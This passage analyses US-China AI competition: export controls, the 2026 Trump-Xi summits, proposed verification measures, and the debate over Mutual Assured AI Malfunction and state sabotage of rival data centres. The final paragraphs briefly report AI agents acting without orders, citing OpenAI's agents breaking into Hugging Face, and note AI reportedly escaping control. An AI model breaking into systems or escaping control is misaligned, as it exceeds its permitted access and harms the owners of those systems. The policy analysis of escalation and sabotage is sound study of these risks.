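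### How American words and chip controls could start a race

American policy could still push China into the race that American policymakers assume is under way. Suppose a Chinese official thinks of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, then hears an American president say that whoever wins AI wins, and sees the United States cut off the supply of advanced chips. The official might conclude that the Americans know something about AGI that China has missed, or that they want to keep China weak, and either conclusion would be alarming.

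China responds to American export controls by spending more on its own chips, keeping more of its research secret and pushing its laboratories to develop frontier AI. American officials take this as proof that China was racing all along, and they tighten the controls. After a few rounds, each government has good evidence that the other is racing, even if neither intended to race at the start.

American statements that could push China to race can also come from outside government. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). A reader in Beijing has little reason to treat this as only one businessman's opinion.

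There is good evidence that the controls worry Chinese officials. In 2024 the two governments met in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI. The Americans wanted to talk about misuse, including by China, but the Chinese concentrated on export controls, which they thought the United States had designed to hamper their AI industry, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). Officials had described the meeting as the first of several, but no others followed. Also in 2024, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

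Chinese officials who cite American beliefs as a reason to build AGI first are harder to find. Officials usually treat the controls as a grievance and a reason for self-reliance. Zhou, for instance, writes that Washington regards AI as an important tool of national security, and mentions reports that American forces used it to select targets in Iran. From this he concludes that the American government is deeply divided over who should control AI, and he doesn't call for China to reach AGI before the United States. So far, American policy seems to have intensified a race to make chips much more clearly than a race to AGI.

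### Whether China would have done the same anyway

China had its own reasons to want advanced AI and chips. Its subsidies for chipmakers and its plan to lead the world in AI came years before the American export controls.

China's reaction to easier access to chips also suggests that it would seek independence in any case. Around the time of the Beijing summit in May 2026, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best. Asia Times reported that Nvidia had delivered none because Beijing was urging companies to favor domestic processors. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described a "paucity of orders".

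But a government might behave this way because a supplier has cut it off before. Chinese companies eagerly bought Nvidia's best chips before 2022. The US export controls probably made a long-standing industrial aim urgent, and relaxing them four years later did not restore China's trust.

Both main accounts of China's AGI aims raise problems for the theory that American beliefs created the race. If Jamestown is right, Chinese governments were pursuing AGI by 2020, before most officials in Washington talked about it. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right, China was still not racing in 2025, despite years of American rhetoric and almost three years of chip controls. Beijing has more recently given AGI higher priority, perhaps in response to American beliefs, but the improvement in AI itself would explain the change at least as well.

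The theory is therefore more convincing as a warning than as an explanation of what China has done so far. It also suggests China may respond more strongly to an American breakthrough than to American speeches.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, where China raised AI as a possible area for cooperation, but they did not discuss it in depth. They gave it much more attention in 2026.

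The first of that year's summits took place in Beijing from May 13 to 15. Afterwards Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked what kind, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). The two leaders told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, gave a hopeful assessment, crediting the meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI.

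Both governments said they wanted "strategic stability", but they meant somewhat different things by it. The White House called two new boards for trade and investment the cornerstone of the agreement. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave the phrase a broader political meaning that included keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting China's "core interests", according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. If both governments accepted such limits, neither could openly seek permanent superiority.

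Xi visited Washington in September. Both governments announced that they had agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The next exchange in a new dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits was due by November, according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

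The new name makes the discussion harder to follow. If officials use it for all AI, the name alone doesn't show whether they mean software that recognises tanks or a machine that could overturn the balance of power.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips shortly before. In public, however, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

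At the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi asked how people should live with machines once the machines begin to think, as two scholars quote him in the Guangming Daily. His concern may well be sincere, but China is behind, so rules that slow everyone down would also benefit it.

The American account of what the two leaders agreed about weapons comes from Bessent, who described the agreement on television the next day. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. Taken literally, this would forbid a drone from choosing its own target after losing contact with its pilot. Bessent then said only that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved, which would allow such a drone as long as a person had ordered the operation.

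The narrower promise would have changed nothing in the American campaign against Iran, because people ordered it, even though software helped choose the targets. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent also said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. He evidently thinks the United States can accept a limit on weapons and still try to win. Such a limit could make a race safer without slowing it.

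### What could reduce the pressure

An agreement could weaken the belief that the winner of a race would dominate, the fear of what the other side is doing, or the incentive to hurry. It would also have to last even while each government suspects the other of cheating.

Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons avoided this problem. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that each government thought the policy wise for its own reasons and did not make its restraint depend on the other's. They negotiated only when and how to announce it. Such a promise needs little verification, because neither side has much reason to break it. A limit on AGI research would need extensive verification, because a government that believed AGI would give it a decisive advantage would expect to gain most by cheating while its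 rival kept to the limit.

| Measure | What it could reduce | What each side would need to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Fear that an accident is an attack | That the other side answers and reports serious incidents quickly |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Fear of a sudden automated attack | Who approves an attack, and how long they have to consider it |
| Dialogue on superintelligence | Belief that the winner could control it | The results of safety tests |
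| Limit on the largest training runs | Incentive to hurry | Chips, data centres and electricity use |
| Promise to respect the loser's autonomy | Incentive to win at any cost | Very little, until it is too late |

The incident channel is the most practical of these measures. If an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital or a power company in the other, a quick explanation could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The channel would do little to weaken the belief in a decisive advantage, although repeated reports of AI escaping control might persuade leaders that even the country that wins a race could be harmed.

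A promise of human involvement is much harder to check. An inspector could watch an exercise and confirm that an officer approved each attack, but the military could change the software the next day. Before the May summit, CNAS (2026) proposed that the two governments let experts discuss AI in nuclear operations in detail. Nuclear operations would be a good place to start, because both governments have already accepted the principle of human involvement there and a mistake would do the most harm.

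On November 30 the British Prime Minister's Office announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20. Independent checks could reduce each side's fear of the other, provided they covered the models that companies and armed forces keep to themselves. Trump's opposition to global rules makes it doubtful that the United States would accept such checks.

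Nothing the American and Chinese governments announced at the 2026 summits clearly limits how fast either may develop AI. A limit on large training runs would address the incentive to hurry more directly than any of their agreements. Inspectors could check compliance by counting chips and measuring data centres' electricity use. But Chinese laboratories have shown how much a company can do with less computing power, so a government that feared a decisive breakthrough might not feel safe even if the inspectors' measurements were accurate.

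## Sabotage and preventive attack by the state that fears losing

A government that expects to lose the race, and doesn't trust an agreement to slow it, can try to damage its rival's AI programme. Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but this was not a preventive attack, because Iran was already at war with the United States. The American analyst Jacob Stokes has written that Washington should in some circumstances consider strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before China develops AGI.

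### Why a promise would not help

Japan's leaders knew in 1941 that the United States was much stronger, but they attacked because they expected Japan's position to keep getting worse. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate.

The leading state could promise not to exploit its advantage, but once it had that advantage, nobody could punish it for breaking the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Even a sincere president cannot bind the next one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. The problem is much milder if the advantage is small, because the weaker state could still retaliate against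 a leading state that broke its word.

As an invented example, suppose a government sees a 40 percent chance that its rival will gain a decisive advantage and use it to subjugate the government's country, and thinks sabotage has an even chance of preventing that. Sabotage then removes 20 percentage points of risk. The government would accept up to a 20 percent chance of starting a war that it considered as bad as subjugation, or 10 percent if it considered the war twice as bad. A government that saw only a 2 percent chance of subjugation would accept hardly any risk of war. Belief in a decisive advantage raises the estimated chance of subjugation, and therefore the risk of war a government will accept.

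### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to turn this temptation into a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state racing for sole possession of superintelligence threatens every other state, whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it, so rivals will disable the project before it is finished. If every state expects this, they reason, none will try for a monopoly, and all will have a reason to accept limits and inspections.

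The threatened state would begin with the mildest measures and escalate if they failed.

| Step | What the threatened state does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what its rival is building and where |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly degrades the training of a model |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupts the rival's AI projects |
| Physical attack | Destroys data centres or other AI infrastructure |
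| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI |

Each side must be able to tell when its rival is getting close. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose one clear warning sign, an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. To detect it, a government would need to know where its rival's chips are and what they are being used for. Spies might find out, but the scheme becomes more stable if the two governments agree to verify the location of chips and allow inspections of data centres. Perhaps AI could do some of the inspecting, so that fewer secrets are revealed.

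They also advise states to build large data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and not to fortify them heavily. States would deliberately leave their most valuable projects open to attack. Mueller mentions the opposite tactic of putting data centres near civilians, so that an attacker has more reason to fear escalation.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, criticize the paper for mixing a forecast of what states will do with advice about what they should do. The forecast is easier to defend than the advice. As Hendrycks and Khoja note, spies and military hackers already prepare to disrupt their rivals' technology, and they would be unlikely to ignore the most important AI projects. But this doesn't mean that governments should rely on sabotage for stability.

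### Where to draw the line

Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a state advances so gradually that its rival never finds the right moment to act. At Anthropic, for example, AI already speeds up researchers a great deal, but people still direct the research, so the company has not crossed the line Hendrycks and his co-authors drew.

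David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that that line comes too late. Once AI can do research alone, superintelligence might follow before a foreign government could notice and respond. He also finds the scheme circular. A state is supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, but it cannot threaten convincingly until inspections let it see when the rival has crossed the line.

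Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. US generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals never specified how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid.

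Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar American policy, the 2018 nuclear posture review, as evidence against MAIM. If a vague nuclear threat is enough to protect the power grid, it might also deter China from sabotaging American data centres. The example shows that deterrence can be vague, but it weakens the case that states would carry out the sabotage MAIM depends on.

Abecassis prefers to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can count. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly proposed in 2023 an international ban on frontier AI development that countries would be willing to enforce by bombing a rogue data centre. An early line is easier to monitor, but it would forbid much useful AI, and governments would have to fight to enforce it long before they felt in danger.

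### Whether sabotage would work

A state could put data centres underground or spread training among many sites to protect them from attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily, that security at most laboratories is remarkably lax, and that attackers could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. This is a reasonable description of the present, but it may no longer be accurate once governments start to prepare for attacks.

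Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers watch a model closely during training and can restart from a saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, which slows both projects without stopping them. Root (2026) gets a similar result from game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In a single round of the game, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, although both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated.

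A delay could still be enough to prevent domination. By Greenblatt's formula for research speed, a laboratory that lost half of its computing power would work at about 73 percent of its former speed if its researchers were people, and at 50 percent if they were AI systems running on the same chips. A year at half speed would set it back six months, so a rival that started six months behind and kept moving at the leader's old pace would have caught up. Sabotage is therefore more useful against a short lead than Abecassis suggests. It does much less to reduce the danger of losing control, because delaying a superintelligence makes it safer only if someone uses the time to improve its safety.

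A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that stealing a model also works as sabotage, since it removes the lead that made the rival dangerous. Theft destroys nothing and is much less likely to start a war, though it would leave two states with the dangerous model.

The political scientist Michael Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Mueller, published some of the earliest objections in 2025. One, as Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. The three also asked why the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that stops its project loses it anyway, so it may as well carry on in case the sabotage fails.

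That is a strong objection to relying on the threat of sabotage alone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a stubborn state would also have to spend heavily on protection, leaving it less for research, and would reveal its hostile intentions by ignoring the early warnings. They think threats tied to the riskiest methods could at least push it towards safer ones. Their reply depends on the higher steps of the escalation ladder, where the state could lose more than its AI project and the risk of war is greatest.

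### Escalation between nuclear powers

Wildeford and Delaney observe that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, especially if they had doubts about what superintelligence could do. Washington could ignore the threat if it knew this, but if it guessed wrong, a crisis over a data centre could become a nuclear crisis.

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which is meant to remove the incentive to strike first. MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first, on evidence that will probably be ambiguous. He and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that would justify an attack.

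Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that states would be tempted to attack even if nobody had proposed a scheme. They think clear steps and regular talks can make attacks less likely and more limited. They also compare sabotage to the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which was meant to stop a weapon rather than to retaliate. That comparison leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

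They add that the scheme does not require the victim to know who attacked it, because a project that might fail is less attractive whoever the attacker is. But they also want early sabotage to communicate growing alarm, which it cannot do if the laboratory mistakes it for a software fault. If the laboratory blames the wrong country, it will be misled about who is alarmed.

### How likely an attack is

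*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI and concludes that the probability is low in absolute terms. This judgement rests on theories of war, since no preventive war over AGI has occurred.

They find that four considerations would affect a government's decision whether to attack: what kind of shift in power it expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. According to the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, the risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these changes to come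 quickly and the first state's advantage to last. If armed forces and companies take years to put AGI to use, a government that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. That seems plausible, because a state with AGI knows that the technology works and may think it can win without heavy losses, while a state without it would have to attack a strong opponent over something that might never be built. So the leader can also be the state that fears losing. But when the United States was the only state with atomic bombs, it did not attack the Soviet Union.

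Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that when people like him tell leaders how powerful AI may become, they could prepare those leaders for it but could also convince them that an attack is worth the risk. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. He admits that the American government has little control over this, because companies and individuals have strong incentives to make big claims and attract investment.

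### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller sorts the ways to discourage a preventive attack into three groups.

| Approach | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Hide, fortify or duplicate facilities, or destroy the rival's means of attack first | Costly, and the attacker can choose whatever remains unprotected |
| Threaten and respond | Promise to retaliate, perhaps against targets unrelated to AI | Hard to believe when an attack is small, and weak if the attacker expects to stay hidden |
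| Reassure and reward | Share technology, open projects to view or leave them vulnerable | Slow to overcome suspicion, and a state can break its promises |

A state that is losing the race might attack its rival's AI projects even if it expected retaliation against its own, as long as the retaliation stopped there, because it would lose less than its rival. Mueller compares this to a chess player who might gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

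Governments will probably combine these approaches, but they can conflict. A state cannot both protect its data centres as well as possible and leave them vulnerable to reassure its rival. Sharing technology may reassure a rival but also help it attack. Mueller therefore favours measures that threaten nobody, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops this into a plan for the United States. The country would make its AI industry resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who reached AGI first.

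Mazarr also proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but he accepts that they trust each other too little for promises alone to work. A state that expected permanent subjugation would have every reason to break such a promise, so the two states have to rely mainly on resilience.

China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it can, and count on using the technology more effectively. An attack would then destroy the research China hoped to copy.

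### Hiding and hurrying

A state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its AI projects and restrict access to them. Some of this improves safety by also keeping dangerous models away from criminals. But a government worried about spies would probably not let outside evaluators such as METR into a laboratory, and researchers elsewhere could not check what the laboratory reported. Its rival would also see less and might assume the worst. Mazarr expects threats of disruption to encourage both secrecy and arms racing.

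Fear of sabotage also discourages testing. Suppose a nearly finished project faces a 10 percent chance of a crippling attack each month. One month of final tests would carry a 10 percent risk of such an attack, and six months would carry a 47 percent risk. The year or two that Amodei wanted for alignment work would look reckless to the project's managers. A leader could reduce the danger by letting its rival see it slow down, but fear of sabotage discourages that openness.

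The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an extreme version of this argument, which describes a "suicide region" where both governments know that AGI is unsafe but fear the other side's AGI more, so each has an incentive to launch an unfinished system first. The argument goes too far in calling it rational to ignore a risk of extinction because everyone shares that risk, since the state that takes it would be destroyed too. But leaders who trusted their own engineers and feared an imminent attack could plausibly act this way.

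Sabotage could also make AI accidents harder to understand. Suppose American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory without orders from anyone, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If the two countries were already sabotaging each other, Beijing would probably blame Washington. American engineers whose model began to misbehave might likewise blame Chinese hackers and search for an intruder, when the fault was in how they had trained the model.
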